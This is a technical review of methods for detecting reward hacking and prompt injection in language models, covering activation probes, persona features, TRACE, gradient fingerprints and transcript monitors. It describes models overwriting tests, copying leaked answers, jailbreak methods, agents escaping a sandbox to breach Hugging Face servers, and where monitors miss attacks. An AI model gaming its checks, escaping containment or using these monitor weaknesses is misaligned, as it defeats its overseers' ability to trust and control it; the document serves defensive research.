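A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Developers pick a layer, run labeled examples through the model and record these numbers. Let $x_j$ be the list for token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest probe as

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

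The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the list. Training adjusts $w$ and a constant $b$ until the logistic function $\sigma(f+b)$ is close to 1 for bad examples and close to 0 for normal ones. The detector flags a text if this value exceeds a threshold. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers of similar accuracy.

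Averaging over tokens can hide a short attack in a long text. Suppose the ten tokens of a malicious request score 5 each and ordinary tokens score −1. If the request comes with ten ordinary tokens, the average is 2. If it comes with 990, the average is −0.94, and a threshold at zero misses it. Taking the highest token score gives 5 in both cases, but longer texts are more likely to contain a high score by chance. One probe that used the highest score wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary prompts that were close to a million tokens long. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. The Gemini study used windows of ten tokens.

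A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the failure. If all the reward-hacking examples came from one model and all the normal ones from another, the probe could learn to tell the models apart instead.

### Probes fitted to reward hacking

This worry applies to *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), in which Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned two copies each of a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on ordinary instruction data and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of reward-hacking examples. They then trained *sparse autoencoders* on the activations. These networks re-express activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and the features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. For each token, a linear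 classifier used these features to estimate the probability that the activations came from the hacking copy. The monitor averaged the estimates over tokens and layers and flagged a response if the average was at least 0.5.

The monitor was also tested on copies of the models that were not used to train it. These copies were trained on data in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacks in the training data, most steadily for Llama and Falcon. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the responses, its F1 score on these mixtures was between 0.76 and 0.95.

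However, F1 can be high simply because hacks are common. If 80% of responses are hacks, a monitor that flags every response has an F1 of 0.89. A bigger problem is that the training labels identify which copy of the model wrote a response, not what the response does, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE*. A harmless answer from the hacking copy therefore counted as a hack in training. The monitor's F1 for Qwen was lowest, at 0.784, on the copy trained only on hacks, even though that copy had supplied the monitor's training data. One would expect this if the monitor flagged nearly everything that copy wrote, including answers that GPT-4o considered harmless.

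When the models reasoned step by step, the monitor's score also changed differently in each, starting high and falling in Llama but rising towards the end in Qwen. These models had all learned to hack by imitating written examples, not through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for exploiting a flaw.

Jiang and colleagues labelled behaviour instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts and feedback from tests. The model could edit the tests in some runs but only read them in others. GPT-5.4 examined the final files in most of the runs and recorded whether they contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The researchers used a simple rule to label the rest, which had failed without changing the tests.

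The prompts told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and the prompts for read-only tests explicitly allowed hard-coded answers. Without that permission, the model cheated in only about 1% of read-only runs, so the hacks were partly a response to an instruction. But the honest runs on the same problem had received the same prompt, and the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each problem before averaging. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt or the problems that invite cheating. The best single activation probe, which averaged the eight highest token scores, had an AUROC of 0.987.

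Detector performance also depended heavily on whether the training labels marked attempted or successful exploits. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has attempted an exploit without succeeding. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained to recognise attempts identified them with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.998. Detectors trained to recognise successful exploits had AUROCs of only 0.13 to 0.65 when tested on attempts, so some of them usually ranked cheating runs as less suspicious than honest ones. This is probably because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the editable-test training runs counted as successful, so training treated the other 97% as normal behaviour.

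### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used no examples of hacking to build their detector. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters, with the two sentences in each pair differing only in whether they expressed the idea of taking an illegitimate shortcut. An invented pair might describe one student who copies from the answer key and another who works through the problems. Using 60 of the pairs, they averaged the difference in activations:

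$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations at the last token of the shortcut sentence and its partner. The shortcut score of any other text with activations $h$ is $h \cdot d$. In all 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner.

They then trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on coding problems by reinforcement learning. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt suggested it. At first, many responses rewrote the function but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that the models' own code couldn't pass. The models went back to trying to solve the problems, seldom succeeded, and after about 25 steps began replacing the tests with print statements that always reported success. This happened with all five random seeds for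 both models.

The average shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate in training runs with access to the tests, and stayed flat in runs without it. The score separated hacked responses from the others with an AUROC of 0.970, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of evaluation followed the hacking less closely. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the shortcut direction. When the researchers rebuilt it from the trained models, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99.

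This is better evidence of a general signal than the high AUROC of a probe trained on hacks, because a direction derived from everyday sentences can't reflect the quirks of a hacking dataset. But the hack was blatant, and both models were small. Wu and Tang also didn't test outside attacks. If an attacker plants a line instructing an agent to replace the tests, the agent may produce the same file without a high shortcut score, since it's only following an instruction. Or the score may depend mostly on the code being written, and would then be high in both versions of the coding example.

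### What a probe adds to reading the output

A simpler detector may work just as well. Jiang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 22 simple features that describe the structure of the code in the final files and whether the tests' inputs and outputs appear in it. The regression's overall AUROC was 0.985, almost the same as the activation probe's.

| Detector | Tests editable | Tests read-only | All problems |
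|---|---|---|---|
| File features | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Activation probe | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| File features and three activation detectors | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The file features did better than the probe when the model could edit the tests, where tampering is easy to see, but worse when any cheating had to be in the solution. The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the judge's labels came from the final files, which favours any detector that reads those files. A hack that left no evidence there would also have been labelled honest.

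An informal, unreviewed experiment with a model of half a billion parameters is a more extreme example. The task was arithmetic, and the reward checker was deliberately designed to also accept a wrong answer printed in the prompt. The model learned to copy that answer. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565. The near-perfect probe may therefore have detected something anyone could read in the output. When the checker also required some written steps, the model stopped hacking and solved the problems. This was a single training run of a tiny model, so it doesn't rule out subtler hacks.

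Probes do have an advantage in timing. When Jiang and colleagues replayed stored runs and applied the probe three quarters of the way through the final attempt, its AUROC was 0.949. That is early enough to interrupt some runs, but the model may already have written the shortcut by then. The probe also had access to the earlier attempts.

In *self-report probes*, developers append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the model's finished work, and a classifier reads the activations at the end of that answer. This had an AUROC of 0.990 to 0.993, slightly better than the best single activation probe, but it took about ten times as long because the model had to process more text. Developers could ask the same question after an injected instruction, but a probe for honesty might miss a hijacked agent that had answered truthfully throughout.

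### Probes fitted to attacks

Jailbreak probes also look very accurate on familiar cases. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Field and Casper collected 10,800 attempts to jailbreak the model Gemma-7B-IT, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. An automatic grader judged whether each attempt worked. They then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responded. On an even mix of successes and failures, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%.

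Then they left one attack method out of training and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the nine methods that worked more than 10% of the time. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the neural network. Guessing would give 50%, and on some methods the probes did worse than that.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, but the drop may have another cause. One method, which puts five invented dialogues before the request, succeeded 83% of the time, while the median across all methods was 4%. The activations also clustered by method. Much of the probe's 93% could therefore have come from identifying the method and predicting success for those that usually work. This would not help with an unseen method, even if successful jailbreaks did share a feature that the probe didn't need to learn.

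These labels also differ from the ones that worked best for reward hacking. They separate successful attacks from failed ones, whereas a monitor needs to separate attacks from ordinary prompts. If a probe trained on successful jailbreaks failed to detect attempted hacks, the difference in labels might be part of the reason.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to distinguish requests for help with cyberattacks from ordinary prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data for most of the probes included no very long prompts or jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks that each of three detectors missed. The windowed probe uses the highest-scoring ten-token window and gives more weight to tokens found to be important in training.

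| Attack | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that gradually turns malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

All three wrongly flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts, but 11.4%, 6.7% and 14.1% of harmless questions about security.

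The averaging probe failed on long prompts for the reason shown in the numerical example. The windowed probe caught most of the attacks that the averaging probe missed, although it hadn't been trained on long prompts. Another type of probe missed 87.9% of these attacks when trained only on shorter prompts and 1.3% when also trained on long ones, but this made training 22 times as expensive. In both cases, the activations contained the information needed to detect the attacks, but the original probe had failed to use it. However, the windowed probe still missed 42.5% of the requests disguised as stories.

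There is little reason to expect these probes to detect reward hacking. They learned to recognise requests about cyberattacks, but a coding agent that overwrites its own tests may have been given an innocent prompt. The probes might also miss a planted instruction to replace a test file. A better candidate for a shared signature would be a feature found while studying either reward hacking or adversarial manipulation and then found to be active in the other.

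### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI researchers found such a feature while studying *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

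To find out what had changed in the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations before any of this fine-tuning. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts had increased and kept the 1,000 most relevant features. They then tested these by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when added and the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted.

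The strongest of the ten features that stood out, labeled "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the main comparison, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature could also give early warning, because it was already clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

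The same feature is strongly active on jailbreaks, particularly those that ask the model to play a character without moral limits. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of cheating on unit tests than in one trained on honest solutions. The increase was smaller than after training on bad advice, and the cheating model still scored zero on the main misalignment test. The feature's activation therefore rises during some jailbreaks, after training on reward hacks, and after training on bad data, which an attacker could cause by poisoning the training set. This is the best evidence so far for a shared internal feature.

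This does not yet establish a shared signature. For the reward-hacking model, the researchers measured the feature on general questions, not while the model was cheating on a test. The result shows that the model had changed, but monitoring a single coding run would require knowing whether the feature is active during the hack. For jailbreaks, they measured the feature on the text of the attack, and it may have been responding largely to the villainous language. If so, a novelist's request for a villain's dialogue would probably activate it too, and it might miss a planted, politely worded request for a new test file.

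Bad training data doesn't always activate the feature either. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found little activity in the feature when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code and wrong answers written by people. A language model had generated the data that activated it strongly. An attacker who poisoned a dataset with vulnerable code written by people might therefore go unnoticed.

Other features may be closer to what reward hacking changes. In a preliminary search of the cheating version of GPT-4o, the researchers found one feature associated with deception and another with descriptions of crimes. Of the features they tried steering with, the crime feature made the original model most likely to remove safety checks. The deception feature was the second most effective at making it claim to have used tools it didn't have.

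### Hacking learned through reinforcement

The cheating version of GPT-4o, like the models of Wilhelm and colleagues, had learned by imitating examples. Reward hacking normally arises through reinforcement learning, where the evidence for the persona feature is only indirect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak). This overlaps strikingly with what attackers do, but the graders openly rewarded incorrect answers, so the model had no hidden flaw to discover.

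They also examined a model of the o3-mini family that had learned to hack unit tests because its grader didn't detect changes to them. By the end of training it hacked about 80% of the time. It showed no misalignment on the main test, but it was more deceptive about tools and more likely to remove oversight than a copy trained with a stricter grader. The researchers had built their sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o, so they couldn't use it to check whether a similar persona feature had become active in either o3-mini experiment.

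Researchers disagree about whether hacking learned this way leads to general misalignment. Wu and Tang cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on misalignment from reward hacking in production training as evidence that hacking can escalate, even to deception that persists after training. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned many hacking strategies through reinforcement learning alone and gained only a slight tendency to prefer them to honest work. It sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar settings but did not become broadly misaligned. A detector for villainous characters would presumably miss a model like that, even if it hacked often.

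*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to measure three narrower signs during reinforcement learning: how the model assesses whether a solution is correct, whether it predicts that the solution will satisfy the proxy, and whether it reasons about exploits. Probes applied to the model's own solutions might only detect that it had started writing hacks, so the model assesses the same fixed set of honest and hacked solutions at each checkpoint. The strength of these signs in the training domain predicted misalignment outside it. However, measurements tend to change together over a training run, so a correlation across checkpoints doesn't establish that one change causes the other. The probes also describe how a model has developed and aren't meant to classify individual responses.

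A probe trained on hacks learned by imitation may not detect hacks learned through reinforcement learning at all. One researcher reports that probes trained on School of Reward Hacks failed to transfer to a model that had learned reward seeking through reinforcement learning. The cosine between the two probe directions was −0.07, so they were almost perpendicular. The source is very weak because it is a short forum post asking for help with publishing a paper, and it gives no sample sizes, error rates or details of the models.

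Even if the number is right, perpendicular probes can coexist with a shared change in the activations. Suppose both kinds of hacking raise two measurements, $a$ and $b$, by 3 each. In the models that imitated hacks, $a$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $b$ of 5, and in the models trained by reinforcement these are reversed. The best linear probe for each group relies almost entirely on the less noisy measurement, so the cosine between the two probes is 0.08, although hacking shifts the averages in the same direction. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own group and 0.67 on the other. The reported failure to transfer is therefore more informative than the cosine, and it needs a proper published test.

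If that failure holds up, what a probe detects depends on how the model learned to hack, much as it depends on the attack method for jailbreaks. However, the shortcut direction transferred from everyday sentences to hacks learned through reinforcement, so a direction fitted to a general idea may transfer better than one fitted to a particular set of failures.

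## Signals in reasoning, actions and training gradients

Wu and Tang's direction responds to the idea of taking a shortcut. A shortcut usually saves work, and developers can measure how much work a model needed without reading its activations or knowing how the evaluator computes its score.

### How much reasoning an answer needed

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Its length is a poor measure of the work involved, because a model that has found the answer in the prompt can still write a page of plausible algebra. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, therefore interrupt the reasoning. Their method is TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. (A dataset of reward hacks has the same name but is unrelated.)

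TRACE cuts a finished chain of thought at several points and forces the model to answer immediately at each one. For math problems, it samples five answers per cut and records the share that the verifier accepts. For coding problems, it samples one program per cut and records the share of tests the program passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this reward against the share of reasoning kept. The score is low if the model has to work out the answer, because it gets little reward until near the end, and high if the model copies a leaked answer, because it gets full reward almost from the start. TRACE flags a response that scores above the starting policy's average.

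The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on tasks with planted flaws. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In another, the verifier also accepted any negative number. To label the hacks, they replaced the ID with a wrong answer, or switched to a verifier without the flaw, and checked whether the model still succeeded.

With the disguised answer, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 on a 3-billion-parameter model, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On coding problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning scored less than 0.1. Reading can miss the negative-number hack because the model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer, but its forced early answers were already negative. KL divergence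 and reasoning length changed in much the same way in hacking and honest models.

TRACE only works if the hack is easier than the task. On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess the answer without reasoning. A model that reasons at length about easy problems gets a high TRACE score even if it isn't hacking. One 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing any reasoning once it had learned to hack, so TRACE had no reasoning to truncate.

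### Effort when an agent obeys a planted line

We can only infer how TRACE would score an injected instruction. The table gives invented results for five runs of the coding agent. Each column shows the share of tests that would pass if the agent had to finish after that much of its reasoning.

| Run | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
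| Replaces the tests, a habit from training | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Replaces the tests because of a planted line | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Fixes the bug and emails out a password because of a planted line | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Deletes the code because of a planted line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TRACE measures how early the proxy is satisfied, but most attackers have no interest in satisfying it. Both runs that replace the tests stand out. The agent that emails out the password looks the same as an honest one, because fixing the bug still takes as much thought. The agent that deletes the code looks less suspicious than an honest one.

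One could instead measure how early in its reasoning a model would give its final answer if forced to answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 to test whether a model's reasoning affected its answers. The deletion would score close to 1, because the agent would be ready to delete the code as soon as it had read the planted line. But if a user asked an agent to rename a file, that would also score close to 1. Obeying a simple command takes little thought whoever wrote it, so low effort is suspicious only when the task should have been hard.

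The threshold is another difficulty because TRACE bases it on the starting policy's average score, and a planted line may work just as well on that policy. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting policy already exploits hints in its prompts, the threshold rises and TRACE misses more. They suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples known to be free of loopholes, which would help here too. However, a deployed agent often has no verifier running, so there may be no reward to plot.

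### Gradient fingerprints

Another detector groups responses by the change to the model's parameters that would make each one more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, call it GRIFT. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, including its chain of thought, they compute the gradient

$$\tilde{g}(x,y) = -\nabla_{\phi} \log p_{\phi}(y \mid x)$$

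Here $\phi$ stands for a small set of extra parameters, called adapters, which the researchers insert into the five layers that change the model's internal representation most. They compute the gradient without updating the model. To get the response's fingerprint, they use a fixed random projection to reduce the gradient to a shorter list of numbers, then rescale that list to length 1.

A gradient combines a model's activations with its prediction errors, which a probe on activations would not normally capture together. For the weights of the model's final layer, the token at position $t$ contributes $(p_t - e_t)\,h_t^{\top}$ to the gradient, where $h_t$ is the activation, $p_t$ the list of probabilities the model gave to each possible token, and $e_t$ a list with a 1 for the token it wrote and 0 elsewhere. The prediction error weights the activation, so a token that the model was sure of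 adds almost nothing. The formula for the adapters is longer but also includes the prediction error. If a model has already read the answer in the prompt, its errors may well follow a different pattern from those of a model working the answer out.

An algorithm called K-means then divides the fingerprints into two groups without knowing what they represent. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses closest to each group's centre and decides which group is hacking. Let $d^{+}$ and $d^{-}$ be a response's squared distances from the centres of the normal and hacking groups. Its hacking score is

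$$S = \frac{e^{-d^{-}}}{e^{-d^{+}} + e^{-d^{-}}}$$

Suppose each fingerprint has two numbers, with the normal centre at (0.8, 0) and the hacking centre at (0, 0.8). A response at (0.6, 0.8) has $d^{+} = 0.68$ and $d^{-} = 0.36$, so $S$ is about 0.58, slightly on the hacking side.

On code with a leaked solution, GRIFT's F1 score was around 80%, against 60% for TRACE and 10% for a language model reading the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the hack was to guess and then invent a justification, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 40%. TRACE's result here may be no better than flagging every response, which would also score 60% if 43% of the responses were hacks. GRIFT had 32 labelled examples, which the other two methods didn't get. The labels don't fully explain its lead, because at most training steps on the mathematics task it also beat a classifier trained with labels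 on activations from the same layers.

The researchers then used the detectors to choose training data. They stopped a reinforcement-learning run before hacking took over, sampled responses the verifier accepted, and fine-tuned the model on those the detector classified as honest.

| Responses used for fine-tuning | Mathematics problems really solved | Coding problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
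| None (model at the stopping point) | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random accepted responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Chosen with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Chosen with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Training on tasks without the leak gave 48.4% and 36.5%, so GRIFT recovered only part of the loss. Continuing reinforcement learning without a filter gave 5.7% and 16.2%.

An agent that obeys an injected instruction might leave a signature similar to that of these hacks. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the model takes its answer from text in the prompt instead of solving the problem. A hijacked agent's actions also depend on text in its context, but so do those of an agent following a legitimate instruction. The honest responses in these experiments came from models solving problems, so they are a poor sample of legitimate instruction-following.

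The rarity of injections is probably the bigger obstacle. GRIFT's F1 score fell once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because K-means tends to find groups of similar size. Three injected runs among 10,000 normal ones would cause the same problem, and K-means might divide the runs by topic or programming language instead. Developers could avoid this by keeping the two cluster centres from an earlier batch and comparing each new response with them, provided the model hadn't changed since. This would test whether a detector fitted to reward hacking also detects injections, which is the experiment needed here.

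Wang, Pham and colleagues cite earlier work that used gradients to detect jailbreaks, including a 2024 method called Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff examines a loss based on whether the model refuses, whereas GRIFT uses the likelihood of the response the model wrote. Gradients therefore seem useful for detecting both reward hacking and jailbreaks, but the two methods may measure quite different quantities.

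### Watching a hack become more likely

GRIFT and TRACE need examples of hacks, but the research group EleutherAI tried to detect a rising tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to sample. The group fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on coding exploits and saved copies during training. It then estimated how often each copy would use other kinds of exploit.

They used *importance sampling*, which samples a rare event more often than it would normally occur and then corrects the estimate to account for this. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit and let it continue. If each of these openings has a probability of one in a million under the model but one in 100 in the collection they sampled from, each hack that follows counts as 0.0001 of a hack. If 50 of 100 samples then end in a hack, the estimated rate is 0.00005.

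The openings have to be ones the model might plausibly write itself, so the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model on problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When they let this copy reason, it often produced natural-looking thoughts that led to an exploit, and they used the first words of those thoughts as the openings.

The estimated rates were useless early in training. For the first copy, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Some later estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The trend in the estimates was more informative. Its slope over copies from about the first five steps predicted which exploits would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses, with an AUROC of 0.90. Including copies up to about step 14 raised the AUROC to 1.00. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave AUROCs of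 0.27 and 0.52. The test had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that hadn't been trained on exploits. The researchers consider the test too easy, and it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

This trend should stay flat under prompt injection, since the planted text doesn't change the model's parameters. It might rise if an attacker poisoned the training data, but probably only for exploits similar to those the developers used to make the openings.

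In the same experiment, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 early hacks contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" and seemed innocent, although the resulting code exploited the verifier. In a later copy of the model, the share was 16.7% of 192 hacks. A reader looking for a stated intention to cheat would therefore miss most hacks early on, when they would be easiest to stop.

### Reading the transcript

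A *transcript reader* is a language model that reads an agent's reasoning, messages and actions and judges whether something is wrong. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that such a reader catches more reward hacking when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions. The companies that build the most capable models now use transcript readers on a large scale. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published by OpenAI on 29 October 2026, describes the company's system, which has four layers before a human responder.

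OpenAI first screens activity with activation probes, which it sets to catch as much as possible even if that causes false alarms. The probes may still miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag (Diario TI, 2026). If the probes missed some behaviour completely, 59 independent occurrences would give a 95% chance that at least one was passed on for review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, reinforcement-learning runs of the most capable models and all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the next layer.

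That layer is a transcript reader, which OpenAI calls a reviewer. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and it looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigating agent reads the rest of the original agent's history, checks what the evaluation was for, and can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

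OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet while taking internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. An internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, and according to Diario TI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials there. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they also accessed solutions to the test in a Hugging Face database.

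No outsider had told the agents to do this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR, which later investigated at OpenAI's request, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they were pursuing a score because of how OpenAI had trained and tested them.

OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of the system, it found that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and it developed the expanded system knowing what had happened. Replaying one incident also doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms. A real case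 in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a flaw in how DNS queries were handled. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The same reviewer would probably have flagged an agent that broke into Hugging Face because of a planted instruction. Escaping a sandbox is unauthorised whatever the reason, and so is overwriting the tests in both versions of the coding example. Of the signals in this section, the reviewer's verdict on the transcript seems the most likely to cover both failures. But this method works by recognising acts that people have forbidden, much like checking a log of changed test files, though with better judgement.

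The reviewer will do worse when the act looks legitimate, as when an attacker plants a line saying that the test file is outdated. An agent that gives this as its reason for replacing the file isn't being deceptive, so the reviewer would probably allow the change unless it knew who wrote the line. Reward hacking may leave no suspicious text outside the agent's own reasoning. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI calls a model more *monitorable* if it states an intention to cheat than if it leaves the intention out. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as saying that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than earlier models.

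### When the cause is unknown

A monitor that detects the act but not its cause is still useful because, whatever the cause, someone first has to stop the agent, cut its access and find out what it changed. Later steps depend on whether the cause was reward hacking or adversarial manipulation.

If the agent learned in training to replace tests, the developer has to repair the verifier and either retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Cleaning the project's files would not stop the agent from doing the same in the next project. If a planted line caused the behavior, the developer should remove it, block its source and restrict what the agent may do with outside text. Repairing the verifier would leave the line in place for the next agent that reads it.

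The right remedy also differs between the company attacked and the company whose models attacked it. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders whether they were reward hackers or hijacked agents, but OpenAI also had to know why its models had intruded. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier and that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The action plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) accordingly includes both tighter network controls and changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning.

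Rerunning the task can help locate the cause. Wang, Joshi and colleagues labelled hacks by changing the hint and rerunning the model, and a developer could do something similar after an alarm. One rerun would remove the suspicious text, and another would keep it but use the model from before reinforcement learning. The shares below are invented and show how often the agent replaces the tests.

| Cause | Current model, text present | Current model, text removed | Earlier model, text present |
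|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learned in training | 90% | 88% | 3% |
| Obeyed injection | 90% | 2% | 85% |
| Learned response to certain text | 90% | 2% | 4% |

The last row describes both a model that has learned to exploit leaked answers, as in the mathematics experiments, and a model with a backdoor. Rerunning the task would show the developer that the model needs retraining on clean data, but not whether anyone had tampered with the old data. To find that out, an investigator would have to trace where the training examples came from.

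## Detecting departures from normal behaviour without examples of the failure

Most of the detectors described so far need prior knowledge of the failure, such as labelled hacks, a known attack or a list of forbidden acts, so they may miss new kinds of failure. An *anomaly detector* learns only from normal cases and flags whatever departs from them. It could therefore catch both reward hacking and adversarial manipulation, even if the two depart from normal behaviour in unrelated ways.

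### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tried this approach on reward hacking in 2022. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on flawed rewards and varied the agents' capabilities, for example by changing the model's size or the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Sometimes behaviour shifted abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. Developers who had watched only weaker agents would have had no warning. The researchers therefore proposed comparing an unknown policy with one that people trust.

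Their simple detectors measured the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action $a$ in the same situation. One such measure is the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_a \sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}}$$

which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If the trusted coding agent overwrites the tests 1% of the time and the new one does so 50% of the time, the distance is 0.48. None of the measures they tried was the best on every task.

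Like KL divergence, this distance can't distinguish a hack from an improvement, and it is zero if a planted line affects both policies equally. A monitor for both reward hacking and adversarial manipulation therefore has to examine individual runs.

### Asking whether the output has its usual cause

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The camera image looked right, but not for the usual reason, which is that the arm has grasped the ball.

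*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for cases where a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal information it holds internally. Its main example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts images of a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same images for a different reason.

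Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let $D$ be a set of trusted situations. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}[f(x)]$$

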